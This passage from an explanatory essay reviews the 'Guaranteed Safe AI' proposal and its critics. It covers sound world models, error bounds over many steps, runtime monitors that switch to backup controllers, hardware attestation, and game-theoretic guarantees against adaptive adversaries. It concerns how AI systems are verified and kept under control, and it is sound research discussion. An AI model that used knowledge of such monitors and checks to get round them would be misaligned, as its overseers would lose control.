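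The world model is much harder, because it should include every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect engineers to write some models by hand, as engineers already do for aircraft controllers, but think a machine will probably have to learn or write the models for systems that deal with people, economies or ecosystems. Those models would carry the risks described in the previous section.

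They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model in three ways. One answer is that the proof can take errors in the model into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and a policy provably meets the specification for n steps of the model, then we should believe that it does so in the real world with probability at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000 steps, the guarantee (1 − ε)^n is about 0.37. This formula is right if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that there has been none so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε, which is 0 here. In both cases, a long plan gets a useful guarantee only if the model is extremely accurate.

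They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to put a limit on everything that could go wrong. Humans might also be unable to audit the attacker's model.

Their last answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit, which is an advantage. But testing the real system relies on a different assumption, that future conditions will resemble the test, and doesn't require a list of everything that can happen. For example, a test on real blocks includes any that are glued, even if the tester never considered glue.

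### Dickson's objections

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, thinks the proposal requires something no engineer has ever had. He compares it with the engineering of the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to prove that the design of its landing computer was free of certain errors, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

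Dickson considers most of the serious threats too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, we would have to simulate a virus in an entire human body for years, starting from measurements that nobody knows how to make. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the machine on the table is the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden changes.

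Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments on Dickson's article that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be easy to verify. He added that physicists already know the basic laws behind everyday events. One commenter objected that engineers use measurements to fill the gaps instead of deriving their models from those laws, and that a person who knew only quantum theory couldn't predict how water freezes under pressure.

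Another commenter described a program that sends harmless-looking requests to a database server on the internet and triggers a bug that nobody knows about. We can prove that a program never runs two motors against each other, because everything involved is in the program. But to prove that the program never harms the server, we would need a model of the server that includes the bug.

### Proving less about more worlds

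Nora Ammann, another co-author, responded in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* to Dickson's claim that supporters mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Ammann wrote that the proposal also covers upper bounds on the probability of failure. The definition in the original paper supports this.

Her main answer is that the model needs to be *sound*, not exact. A sound model may be vague, as long as it never excludes anything that can happen. If it implies only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, we can still prove that something with a melting point of 60 degrees won't melt. The bound of 0.95 for two pickups likewise allows for any dependence between the attempts.

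For DNA, Ammann suggests that we could avoid simulating a body by checking whether any protein that a virus's genes code for could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. Like most cautious models, this check would also reject some useful things, such as certain gene therapies. It answers a narrower question than Dickson's, because a sequence that can't infect a human cell might still code for a toxin. The proof would also depend on a model of how proteins interact, and that model would itself have to be sound.

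Ammann also relies on *runtime monitors*, programs that compare what happens with what the model predicts and switch to a simple backup controller if the two disagree. One critic, commenting on Ammann's reply, argued that models that are both useful and sound are unrealistic, and that monitoring would be pointless if we really had a guarantee.

The second part of that criticism is wrong. The guarantee is conditional, and a monitor checks the conditions. A robot that stops after two failed pickups in a row would stop on only one block in 400 if the usual model were right. If 5% of blocks are glued, it stops on one in 20, and its owner soon finds out that something is wrong. But a monitor can't undo an irreversible event that nobody foresaw, like the broken cup.

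The backup controller can also shorten the proof. In one design Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show that for the next two steps the system will stay in states from which the backup can recover. An error in the model of the main controller then needn't cause a failure, as long as the monitor notices it in time and the backup works. There are still as many opportunities for error, since 500 periods of two steps add up to 1,000 steps.

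Ammann proposes using cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware to establish which machine the proof is about. A signature can show that nobody has swapped the software since it was checked, but people still have to inspect whether the hardware matches its description.

### Other agents who adapt

All the models so far assume that the probabilities don't depend on which plan the agent chooses. This assumption may fail when other people respond to what the agent does. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without trouble. Human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, which would make the car's record a poor guide to its future safety.

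Suppose a robot can guard one of two doors each night, and a burglar has tried the left door nine times out of ten. In an MDP built from records of these attempts, the plan "always guard the left door" succeeds with probability 0.9. The burglar then notices the plan and switches to the right door, and the success probability drops to 0. The estimate of 0.9 was correct for a burglar who hadn't yet seen the plan. Because he can respond to the plan, data about his past choices can't give a fixed probability for what he'll do next.

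The robot can still get a guarantee by treating the problem as a game. If it tosses a fair coin every night to choose which door to guard, and the burglar can't see the result, it guards the right door with probability 1/2 whatever he does. No policy guarantees more. This probability is lower than 0.9, but the proof requires no assumption about the burglar's habits.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for human behaviour in general. The world model would list a set of ways each person might behave, without probabilities, and the verifier would have to prove the specification for all of them. It is hard to decide how large to make the set. If drivers may do anything, one of them can ram the car, and no plan for driving in traffic has a useful guarantee against collisions. If the designer assumes that no driver will do so on purpose, the proof depends on a claim about people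 that may be false.

A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could construct a sound model of human psychology. Ammann had already conceded much of this difficulty in the reply, which describes the approach as less suitable where the result depends on what individual people do, and as unpromising for chatbots. It recommends starting with systems that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

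### The state of the work in late 2026

Finding proofs has become much easier. Ammann reported that automatic theorem provers had gone from solving 26% of the problems in one standard test to 63% within a year, and Stein and colleagues' machine-written proofs continue that trend. Dickson had expected AI to help find proofs, and his doubts were about the models and specifications.

Arya and colleagues' checked rule lists come close to a small version of the whole proposal, with a world model, a specification and a verifier. But neither their guarantees nor Stein and colleagues' proofs cover the step from the model to a physical machine, the step that worried Smith, Fetzer and Dickson.

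Both sides expect proofs to make software more secure, and neither expects a proof that a chatbot is harmless. They disagree about the physical systems between these cases, where a sound model might exist but might be so conservative that no useful plan passes verification. More theorem proving won't settle this disagreement. A good test would be to choose one such system, such as part of an electrical grid, publish the model and the proven bound in advance, and compare the bound with the results of several years of operation. Several years would be too short for failures as rare as those on aircraft.
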